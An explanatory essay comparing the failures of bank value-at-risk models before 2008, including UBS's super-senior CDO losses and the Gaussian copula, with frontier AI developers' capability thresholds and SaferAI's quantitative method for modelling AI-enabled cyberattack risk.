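# Can quantitative AI risk models avoid the failures of pre-crisis financial risk metrics?

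## Risk estimates and the decisions that rest on them

Value-at-risk (VaR) measures how much money a bank could lose on its trading portfolio. Banks have used it since the 1990s to decide how large a position a trader may hold, and regulators have used it to decide how much capital a bank needs. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now face a similar decision about whether to release a system. They first assess what harm it could cause, and some have begun to estimate that harm numerically.

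In both finance and AI, someone compares a risk estimate with a limit and gives approval if the estimate is low enough. People who want that approval help produce the estimate. There are good reasons to involve them, since the traders and engineers closest to a portfolio or an AI system know it best, and an outsider would need years to catch up. But a low estimate may then mean either that the risk is low or that the people who produced the estimate biased it downward, perhaps without noticing.

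### How a bank computes value-at-risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank reports a one-day 99% VaR of $2 million, it expects to lose more than $2 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

Historical simulation is the most popular way to calculate VaR, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Historical Simulation and Extreme Value Theory*. The bank takes, say, 501 days of market prices, which give 500 day-to-day changes. It applies each change to the portfolio it holds today, not the one it held at the time, and sorts the 500 hypothetical daily results from worst to best. In *Implementing Risk Forecasts*, Danielsson (2025) finds the VaR's position in this list by multiplying the number of results by the chosen probability. With a probability of 0.01, that is 500 × 0.01 = 5, so the VaR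 is the fifth-worst loss.

A hypothetical $100 million portfolio has a one-day 99% VaR of $2.3 million, and its six worst results are losses of $3.9, $3.1, $2.8, $2.5, $2.3 and $2.2 million. The number of losses larger than $2.3 million affects the VaR, but their size does not, so the VaR would be the same if the worst loss had been $39 million.

This method needs no theory about how losses are distributed, but it assumes that tomorrow will resemble one of the 500 days in the list. Danielsson finds that it works well in stable markets and badly when market behavior changes, as it did in 2008. Its estimates are also noisy, which he showed by drawing artificial returns from a known distribution, where the correct VaR is known, and computing the VaR thousands of times. On his chart, the estimates run from about $20 to $120 with 500 days of data, and from about $43 to $48 with 100,000 days, which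 is about four centuries of trading.

A second way to estimate VaR uses volatility. If daily results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the 99% VaR is about 2.33 times their standard deviation, so a bank needs only the volatility of each holding and the correlations between them. In October 1994, J.P. Morgan published its internal version of this method as RiskMetrics. According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free set of volatilities and correlations for roughly twenty markets. There was little standardisation at the time, and RiskMetrics became the benchmark.

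### Why a lower figure saved the bank money

A capital requirement is the amount of shareholders' money that a bank must hold against losses, though the rules also count some long-term debt. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors or lenders, so capital is an expensive way to fund a bank. A bank that needs less capital for each trade can do more trades.

In 1993 the Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors from a dozen countries, proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks should hold against trading losses. The banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee agreed, and Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the terms. A bank had to compute a 99% VaR every day, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, from at least one year of data. Its requirement was then the higher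 of two amounts:

- the previous day's VaR;
- three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days.

A bank could calculate its ten-day VaR by scaling up its daily figure, typically by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The portfolio above, with a steady one-day VaR of $2.3 million, has a ten-day VaR of about $7.3 million and needs about $21.8 million of capital. Each dollar the bank takes off its one-day VaR, and keeps off for sixty days, therefore lowers the requirement by about $9.50. This incentive can bias the figure downward even when everyone is honest, if people look harder for mistakes that make it too high than for mistakes that make it too low.

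The Basel Committee gave several reasons for the multiplier of three: extreme price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. Many banks complained that the multiplier was too high and might discourage the use of models, and some argued that their models were so precise that they needed no multiplier. The Committee kept it but relaxed its rule for combining risks. Its earlier draft would have required banks to add up their VaR for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, as if large losses could occur in all four at once. The final version let a bank use the correlations it had measured between them, which usually gives a smaller total, if its supervisor was satisfied with how it measured them.

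The one-year minimum was a compromise too. The Basel Committee noted that a short data period could produce a very low risk measure if it fell in an unusually long calm, while a long period would make the measure slow to respond when markets changed. A year holds about 250 trading days, which puts the 99% VaR between the second- and third-worst results. Danielsson recommends a sample of at least three divided by the probability, or 300 days at 1%, which is more than the regulatory minimum. Banks still had a good deal of choice within the rules.

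The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* concluded that the rules in place during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, which were based on the 1996 amendment, did not capture some key risks.

### What an AI developer decides before release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a release, it must decide whether to go ahead, who gets access and which safeguards to use. These include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on customers, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run it.

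Much of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, not how much harm follows. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested whether its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help with biological weapons. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, had it attempt parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The trials with novices aim to measure uplift, which is how much the AI system increases an attacker's chance of success or the resulting harm.

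The developer's response to the results depends on its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection, and nine give conditions for halting a deployment. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

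OpenAI has two levels. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model must wait for release until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and a Critical one needs safeguards during development as well. (OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

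OpenAI applied these rules to a model called Astra. On September 1, 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Meeting the threshold triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards but did not prohibit release.

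### Why a capability threshold is not yet a risk estimate

A risk estimate is a figure or range for how likely and how large the harm from an AI system is. Astra's designation gives neither the likelihood nor the size of the harm. It establishes that the model could do something dangerous, but not how many people would try to misuse it, how many would get past the safeguards, how many of those would have succeeded with older tools anyway, or how much damage the rest would do. The same model, with the same capability, could carry very different risks depending on whether its developer offered it only to fifty vetted security firms or let anyone download it.

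*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model and says that developers have mostly published the inputs. It defines a full model as one with scenarios that trace each step from the source of the danger to the harm, and a likelihood and severity for those steps. A developer with capability thresholds alone is in roughly the position of a bank that limits its traders only by the type of security they may buy. Such a rule can be useful, and may be quite strict, but it does not measure how much the traders could lose.

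In the log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) says its new Risk Reports "quantify risk" across all the models it has deployed. The policy requires each report to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each kind of threat and overall, and to explain whether the benefits justify it. But the required contents do not include a probability, and the policy has no risk limit in the banking sense, a level of estimated risk above which a position or a deployment is not allowed.

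The thresholds are getting harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anyone producing a risk estimate therefore starts from inputs that already contain a good deal of opinion.

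### Who gains from approval and who bears the loss

A low VaR lets a bank's trader hold a larger position, which can mean a larger bonus for the trader and a higher return on the same capital for shareholders. If the trade goes wrong, the shareholders lose first. Creditors, and taxpayers if a government steps in, bear only the losses that exceed the bank's capital. Shareholders therefore have some reason to want an accurate VaR, but less than if they had to cover every loss.

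An AI developer gains revenue and market position when it releases a model, and its staff gain if they own shares. Customers gain too, sometimes a great deal, so they lose out if a release is wrongly refused. But the worst losses fall mostly on people who had no part in the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) gives the example of a terrorist who uses an AI system to develop a bioweapon, which harms society at large. The developer might face lawsuits or lose customers, but its losses would be small beside the damage, and no rule like that of 1996 makes it set money aside in proportion to its own risk estimate. In this respect the AI developer's position looks worse than the bank's, because its interest in avoiding losses does less to offset the approval incentive (whatever a person or organisation gains if a project is approved).

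The two cases also differ in who sets the threshold. Supervisors chose the 99% confidence level, the ten-day holding period and the multiplier of three, and the banks supplied the VaR. An AI developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and makes the decision itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what to deploy. If Anthropic's case depends largely on the argument that other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve.

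Regulation has so far left most of this in place, partly because it grew out of the companies' own policies, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. California's Senate Bill 53, in the text METR reproduces, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but still lets them choose the thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has companies define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and makes the use of risk estimates optional.

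### Three separate questions

When a bank or an AI developer approves something because of a low risk estimate and a disaster follows, saying that the model failed could mean any of three things, and each requires a different fix.

A flawed method can produce a wrong risk estimate even when people apply it honestly and carefully. A bank can follow every step of historical simulation and still get a value-at-risk (VaR) figure that is far too low because the 500 days of market data it used happened to be calm. An AI developer can run its tests carefully and still miss an ability that users discover a week after release. Better data and risk models help reduce these errors.

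A sound method can still be applied with bias. Suppose the bank's analysts try four reasonable periods of data and get one-day VaRs of $2.3, $2.6, $2.9 and $3.1 million. Each figure is defensible, but if they report $2.3 million because it is the lowest, the number partly reflects what the bank wanted. Reporting it instead of $2.6 million lowers the bank's required capital by about $2.8 million. AI assessors have the same freedom when they choose which experts to ask, which test results to count and when to stop testing. A more refined model does not remove this freedom and may add to it, because it has more settings to choose.

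A risk estimate can be sound and unbiased and still have no effect on the decision. If a trader's VaR is $2.3 million against a limit of $2 million, a manager can raise the limit to $2.5 million. Similarly, an AI developer that finds its model has crossed a risk threshold can rewrite the threshold. Such changes don't prove bad faith, because sometimes the old limit was wrong. The important questions are who had the power to change the limit, and whether they had to give their reasons before they knew which limit would let the project proceed.

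## Sorting the failures of value-at-risk up to 2008

In 2007 and 2008 banks lost far more than their VaR figures had implied, for at least five reasons. VaR leaves out the size of the worst losses. Banks estimated it from unusually calm years. Some of their most dangerous holdings barely entered the calculation. Many banks reacted to the same risks in the same way, which made the losses larger. And some managers trusted the figure when other evidence contradicted it. A bank could fix any one of these problems and still fail because of another.

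One sign of trouble was the number of exceptions, days on which a bank lost more than its reported VaR. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a review of eleven large banks and securities firms by regulators from five countries, reports two to sixteen exceptions per firm in the third quarter of 2007. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct 99% VaR should produce about 0.6 exceptions on average. If days are independent, two or more exceptions would occur in only about one quarter in eight, and sixteen would be practically impossible.

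The count combines exceptions with different causes, though. Most came from a jump in market volatility. Others occurred when firms that had kept hard-to-sell securities on their books at old prices marked them down all at once.

### Losses beyond the cutoff

Suppose a position has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion over the period that VaR covers, and otherwise breaks even. Its average loss is $9 million, but its 99% VaR is zero because it loses money less than 1% of the time. A trader could hold any amount of it without breaching a VaR limit.

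Some real positions come close to this. Someone who sells insurance against a market crash collects small premiums on most days and very occasionally pays out a very large sum. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Danielsson (2001) warned that VaR depends on a single point in the range of possible results, so a trader can design trades to lower it. He also pointed out that a bank should expect its losses to exceed a one-day 99% VaR about 2.5 times a year, and that these ordinary bad days reveal little about the losses that bankrupt a bank.

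The VaR of a bank's combined positions can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. If two trading desks each hold the position above, and the two positions are independent, the chance that at least one loses $1 billion is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%. That is more than 1%, so the bank's combined VaR is $1 billion even though each desk reports zero. The bank therefore can't control its total risk by limiting each desk's VaR.

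Expected shortfall, the later fix, is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, or in the worst 2.5% under the Basel Committee's later rules for trading capital. The $1 billion loss occurs in nine-tenths of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the position's 99% expected shortfall is $900 million. In the previous section's $100 million portfolio, the five worst losses out of 500 average $2.9 million. If the worst had been $39 million instead of $3.9 million, the expected shortfall would have been $9.9 million, with no change in VaR.

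This fixes the definition but not the lack of data. The average is calculated from only five observations, and 500 days of prices will usually not include a loss that occurs once in twenty years. Macrosynergy's *The risks in statistical risk measures*, which summarises a 2016 paper by Jon Danielsson and Chen Zhou, reports that both measures are close to random noise at the sample sizes banks commonly use. It would take half a century of daily data to make the estimates as reliable as the theory predicts.

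### Estimates from calm years

When the firms in the supervisors' review replaced earlier, calmer data with data from the second half of 2007, their VaR rose by anywhere from about 10% to at least 200%. For most firms it rose by 30% to 80%. An increase of that size would have raised a VaR of $2.3 million to roughly $3.0 to $4.1 million, with no change in what the bank owned.

This error tends to be largest at the worst time. Danielsson (2022) argues in *Perceived and actual risk* that the risk models measure is negatively correlated with the underlying risk. During a boom, prices rise steadily and measured volatility falls. If it halves, a bank can double its positions within the same VaR limit, so its positions are largest just before prices collapse.

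Running a second model may not reveal the problem. In *Model risk of risk models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017) found that different risk models give similar readings in calm periods and diverge in distressed ones. In 2006 a bank could have run several models, found that they agreed, and taken the agreement as a sign of accuracy, even though they all used data from the same quiet years.

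After the crisis began, many firms planned to give recent prices more weight, so that VaR would rise sooner. But recent data can be less volatile than older data, as one firm in the supervisors' review found for one type of risk. Several others saw value in calculating VaR twice, once from the very recent past for early warning and once from a long period that includes earlier crises. The Basel Committee required a version of this in 2009, adding a second VaR based on a year of financial stress. Neither approach helps much with a product that did not exist during earlier crises.

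### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities backed by US subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. In April 2008 it published a report to shareholders on the causes. The Swiss regulator, the Federal Banking Commission, also investigated, and its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's main findings.

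The largest losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools mortgage securities and divides the claims on the pool into layers, or tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and then move up. The "super-senior" tranche at the top loses money only after every tranche below it is wiped out, so rating agencies gave it their highest rating, AAA. UBS held about $50 billion of these tranches. Some were left over from CDOs it had created, because they paid too little interest to attract buyers. But UBS had also bought $20.8 billion of them from other banks, according to the shareholder report quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

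For many of these positions, UBS bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Its analysis of past price movements indicated that this was enough, and the desk "considered the position as fully hedged". On a $1 billion position with 3% protection, a 30% fall would cost the bank $270 million. By the end of 2007, the partly protected positions had accounted for about 63% of UBS's super-senior losses.

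UBS's risk reports showed positions after subtracting hedges, so positions that counted as fully hedged did not appear in them. Key reports therefore omitted the super-senior tranches, which staff regarded as "VaR neutral". UBS's risk limits did restrict its traders, since the bank had repeatedly refused requests to raise them before the crisis. But the super-senior holdings added so little to measured risk that the limits did not stop them from growing.

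Other firms, like UBS, treated a new product like an old one. Super-senior tranches had little price history, so some firms used the low volatility of AAA-rated corporate bonds instead. According to the supervisors, this failed because a CDO is more exposed to shocks that hit the whole economy than a company is, since a company usually gets into trouble for reasons of its own. As losses use up the lower tranches, each further default also matters more to the top one. A longer history of corporate bond prices would not have revealed these differences.

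In early 2008 UBS stopped including its US mortgage positions in its daily VaR. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that the bank considered VaR inadequate for positions that were so hard to sell. The bank's judgment was probably right, but its published VaR no longer covered some of its most troubled holdings. A bank that takes a risk out of its model needs another control for it. The Swiss regulator thought a limit on the face value of the super-senior tranches would have offset the weakness in VaR, but UBS had no such limit for most of its business lines.

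### The Gaussian copula and its correlation assumption

The safety of a senior tranche depends on how likely many loans are to default together. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities, such as each loan's chance of default, into probabilities for all the loans at once. The Gaussian copula does this with normal distributions. It became a standard way to price CDO tranches after the actuary David Li applied it to defaults in 2000.

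In its simplest form, the model gives each loan a score:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M stands for the state of the economy and is the same for every loan. Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. If each loan has a 5% chance of default, it defaults when its score is below −1.645, the cutoff for the lowest 5% of scores. The correlation ρ (rho) sets how much M affects each score. If ρ is zero, defaults are independent and a large pool will always lose close to 5% of its loans, while if ρ is one, either every loan defaults or none does.

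For a very large pool, the share of loans that default in a given economy is

Φ((−1.645 − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. In a severe recession with M = −2, about 11% of the loans default if ρ is 0.05 and about 26% if it is 0.30.

Now take a tranche that loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default, and assume that lenders recover nothing from a defaulted loan. The formula gives these results:

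| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01%, or 1 in 8,800 |
| 0.10 | 0.37%, or 1 in 270 |
| 0.30 | 4.3%, or 1 in 23 |

The average default rate is 5% in every row, and the correlation alone determines whether the tranche is almost riskless or quite dangerous. At a correlation of 0.10, the tranche's 99% VaR over the life of the loans would be zero.

Nobody can observe this correlation directly, and house prices had been rising across most of the United States. The Senior Supervisors Group found that firms with larger problems often kept using correlation estimates from more favourable markets. CDOs made the error worse because the securities they pooled were often themselves tranches that were safe only if defaults did not cluster.

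The formula itself also has a weakness. For any correlation below one, it makes extreme events look nearly independent, however closely the loans move together in ordinary times. But I would not blame only the mathematics, because the same formula with a correlation of 0.30 would have given a clear warning.

### Losses that banks cause each other

Historical simulation assumes that tomorrow's price changes don't depend on what banks do. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) argues that the most damaging shocks arise inside the market, from people reacting to each other. Its first example is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently on its opening day in 2000. If thousands of pedestrians walk independently, the chance that they all fall into step is close to zero. But when the bridge moved slightly, everyone shifted their weight at the same time to keep their balance, which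 pushed it further. In later tests, the wobble grew sharply once more than 156 people were on the bridge.

Something similar happened in the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fall to cap losses. It works for one fund if others are willing to buy. In the three trading days before the crash, the market fell about 10%, and the funds' formulas implied sales of about $12 billion. The funds had sold only about $4 billion, so they still had about $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday.

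VaR limits can have the same effect. When Russia's financial crisis hit in 1998, volatility for some assets rose from 16 to 40, which pushed many institutions over their risk limits at once. Danielsson's 2001 paper argues that they then sold similar assets, which lowered prices further and made buyers harder to find.

Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, disagreed. He examined whether VaR-based capital requirements had destabilised markets, particularly in 1998, and *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* reports his conclusion in its title. The 1996 formula partly supports him because it used a sixty-day average. If a bank's one-day VaR jumped from $2.3 million to $4.1 million, its capital requirement would rise by only about $0.3 million a day. A trader with a VaR limit of $2.5 million, by contrast, would have to cut the position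 by about 40% immediately. So VaR could have contributed to forced selling even if the capital rules did not.

The evidence from 2007 is clearer about shared assumptions than about sales triggered by VaR. UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup all kept super-senior tranches, and UBS's desk was convinced that it could sell its $50 billion holding at short notice. That might have been true for one bank in a normal market, but it was not true when other banks held the same assets and buyers had disappeared. To solve this, a bank would have had to ask who else owned these assets and what would happen if they all sold, rather than collect more accurate data on past prices.

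### Firms that checked the number against other evidence

The firms in the supervisors' review faced the same market, but their results differed widely. Some had identified the main risks by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still affordable. At others, senior managers did not discuss the problem until 2007, when fixing it was already becoming too expensive.

The firms that avoided large unexpected losses still used VaR, but they compared it with other measures, including the face value of their positions. They doubted the AAA ratings and had their own staff examine the underlying loans. Some told the staff who bought mortgage securities about the rising defaults in the firm's consumer lending businesses. After the crisis began, some made traders sell part of a position just to find out what it was worth.

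The firms with larger losses tended to accept the results of their main risk system without checking them against other tools or expert judgment, an approach the supervisors call "mechanical". UBS had plenty of contrary evidence. Its research analysts were publishing signs of trouble in the subprime market, although they did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer. Its internal auditors had told a risk committee that the lower tranches of a CDO could erode suddenly. The committee asked for a deeper analysis, which arrived after the crisis had started.

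The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' practices, so they may have noticed good habits more readily at the successful ones. They also studied only eleven firms, and their review ended with 2007, before the worst of the crisis. Still, the finding about face value is fairly convincing because it matches the details of what happened at UBS.

### What Taleb and Jorion disagreed about

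Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, had called VaR charlatanism a decade earlier, in the Derivatives Strategy interview *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996). He objected that it was supposed to measure the risk of rare events, whose probabilities nobody can estimate. He thought false confidence in the figure would lead banks to take larger positions than they would with no figure at all, just as a pilot with a faulty altimeter will crash when one with no altimeter would look out of the window. He also expected traders to look for gaps in the model, since they typically earned a share of their profits and paid nothing towards their losses.

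Taleb (1997) wrote *Against Value-at-Risk* in reply to Jorion's defense of VaR. By Taleb's account, they agreed on many core points, but Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods and Taleb wanted to suspend it. Taleb preferred less borrowing and a list of crisis scenarios that gave the loss in each but no probabilities. He rejected the argument that VaR would have prevented the losses of Orange County, California, which had gone bankrupt in 1994. He said the county had borrowed too much and that anyone could have seen this without a statistical model.

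The crisis supports Taleb's warning about false confidence. UBS set no hard limits on the growth of its balance sheet until mid-2007, and the Swiss regulator blamed this partly on over-confidence in the bank's other risk controls. Taleb's prediction about gaps in the model was also fairly accurate. Several firms' systems assigned zero risk to a bond combined with insurance against its default, although their prices can diverge when a large position is hard to sell. However, the supervisors had not found that this gap directly caused major losses.

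Jorion's remedy has more support than Taleb's. The better firms supplemented VaR instead of abandoning it, and one found a 95% VaR useful as an early warning because losses exceed it more often. The supervisors did not compare firms that used VaR with firms that did not, so their review does not show whether a misleading figure is worse than none.

Some firms saw the danger in 2006, so Taleb's further claim that "nothing truly harmful can be predictable" goes too far. He was more perceptive in predicting that bankers would use VaR as an alibi and blame their losses on unforeseeable events. Even the Swiss regulator's report says that no one could have foreseen the practical implications of the crisis.

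### Which failures depended on incentives

An unbiased modeller could have made most of these mistakes. The approval incentive made several of them more likely or more costly.

| Cause | Could it hurt an unbiased modeller? | What an approval incentive adds |
|---|---|---|
| Losses beyond the cutoff | Yes, if the bank relies on VaR alone | Traders gain from positions whose losses fall beyond it |
| Calm data | Yes | A reason to prefer the calmest period the rules allow |
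| Risk left out of the model | Yes, especially with new products | Less reason to question a hedge that removes a position from the reports |
| Shared reactions | Yes, however good the bank's own data | A reason to copy profitable trades that need little capital |
| Reliance on one number | Yes, if the people who use the estimate ignore other evidence | A reason to discount warnings that would stop growth |

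The Swiss regulator found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. Those who built up the positions believed the bank was well protected. They kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests they did not expect a collapse.

But a sincere belief can still be biased. UBS wanted to catch up with its competitors, and its risk controllers were under daily pressure to make quick decisions that were good for business. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the mortgage teams asked for higher risk limits in 2007 while the bank's analysts warned about subprime. UBS also conceded in its shareholder report, according to Lanka Business Online, that its pay system gave employees too little reason to protect the bank in the long term.

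According to the regulator, UBS staff had harsher assumptions available that might have anticipated the crisis, but discarded them as unrealistic. They may have done so in good faith, since nothing in their historical data looked that bad. But a bank that wants to grow has much more reason to seek a second opinion when someone rejects a mild assumption than when someone rejects a harsh one.

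## Building a quantitative estimate of AI risk

A bank calculates value-at-risk from hundreds of days of actual prices. An AI developer has no such record for a model that nobody has used yet, and the worst harms it worries about have never happened. The developer has to describe the chain of events that would lead to the harm, estimate each part of it, and combine the estimates.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a method for doing this in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

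1. Choose a few scenarios to represent the ways an AI system could cause harm.
2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to work, and how much damage a successful attack does.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what the AI system can do. In practice these are mostly scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
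5. Ask experts how much each part would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm for each draw.

The result is a claim such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion", which a developer or regulator can compare with a risk limit.

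### A ransomware example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at writing and analyzing software. Its assessors worry about ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. They model one scenario in which criminal groups make 1,000 attempts a year on mid-sized companies. An attempt succeeds only if the group completes four steps.

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with the model |
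|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Run malicious software without setting off the defenses | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reach the servers that hold important data | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Copy and lock the data before anyone intervenes | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| All four steps | 0.02 | 0.045 |

Each figure is a group's chance of completing a step once it has completed the earlier ones, so the assessors can multiply the figures. Successful attempts rise from 20 a year without AI to 45 with the model. At an average of $5 million per success, annual harm rises by $125 million, from $100 million to $225 million. This exceeds the developer's limit of $100 million a year for added harm, so on this estimate the developer cannot release the model as planned.

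The chance of completing each step rises by at most ten percentage points, but the chance of completing all four more than doubles because the relative increases multiply (1.2 × 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 2.25).

### Where the numbers come from

SaferAI sorts possible cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which gives about 560 combinations. It keeps a few that are realistic, have been common in the past and seem likely to get worse with AI. This selection favors familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues consider that acceptable for a twelve-month forecast because new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over that time. The argument is weaker for a developer that publishes its model's weights, since it can't take them back after a year.

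Breaking an attack into narrower steps makes each step easier for an expert to estimate and more likely to match a benchmark. But experts may imagine different ways of carrying out the same step, and any route the analyst leaves out has zero probability in the model. The analyst must also decide how alternative routes combine. Suppose a group has a 30% chance of getting in with deceptive emails and a 30% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If it can try both, and the two are independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. If it can try only one, its chance is 30%.

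The figures without AI come from incident reports, historical rates and expert reviewers. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, SaferAI falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and gave all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three false ones, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three false numbers.

To estimate the figures with AI, SaferAI picks about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. It asks experts to assume a given task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and then to estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using that model could write a certain type of malware. The answers link benchmark scores to risk. When a new model comes out, the developer can test it and use its score to estimate the risk without asking the experts again.

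The experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists when data are missing.

The simulation needs a full distribution for each quantity, not only a best guess. Suppose an expert thinks that a successful attack most likely costs $4 million, but that it could cost anywhere from $1 million to $13 million. For quantities like this, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is

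(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Here that is (1 + 16 + 13) / 6 = $5 million, the figure in the ransomware example. An analyst who instead used the most likely value, $4 million, would multiply it by the 25 extra successes and get $100 million, which is within the limit.

Even the average may leave out the worst cases. Murray and colleagues warn that their experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average attack, not variation between attacks, so the method probably underestimates risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage. If one successful attack in a thousand caused $5 billion of damage and the experts overlooked such attacks, the true average would be about $10 million, and the added harm would be about $250 million. With 20 successful attacks a year, one this large would happen about once in fifty years, so the historical record would probably not contain one.

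### When the errors move together

The experts' probabilities will be somewhat wrong, and the error in the final estimate depends heavily on whether they are all wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true value of each of the four probabilities is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the stated value. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the same error with and without AI.

If the four errors are independent, the expected product does not change, because the average of 0.5 and 1.5 is one for every step. If the errors move together, either all four probabilities are too high or all four are too low. The expected product is then

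(0.5⁴ + 1.5⁴) / 2 = (0.0625 + 5.0625) / 2 ≈ 2.6

times the original.

| Added harm a year | Chance if the errors are independent | Chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 6% | 50% |
| $23 million | 25% | 0 |
| $70 million | 38% | 0 |
| $211 million | 25% | 0 |
| $633 million | 6% | 50% |
| Average | $125 million | $320 million |

A single cause could affect every step. For example, companies' defenses may be worse than the experts believe, or the AI model may be more capable than its tests indicated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating every connection is hardly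 practical, since even ten quantities form 45 pairs.

SaferAI's method captures some of these connections. Each run of the simulation uses one expert's answers throughout, so a pessimist's estimates are used together, and the probabilities of different steps depend on the same benchmark scores. The method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers. Banks made a similar mistake about mortgage defaults when they used the Gaussian copula with too low a correlation.

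### SaferAI's estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of infrastructure.

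The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required about 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. They worked in two rounds with an online discussion in between, a format known as a Delphi study. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

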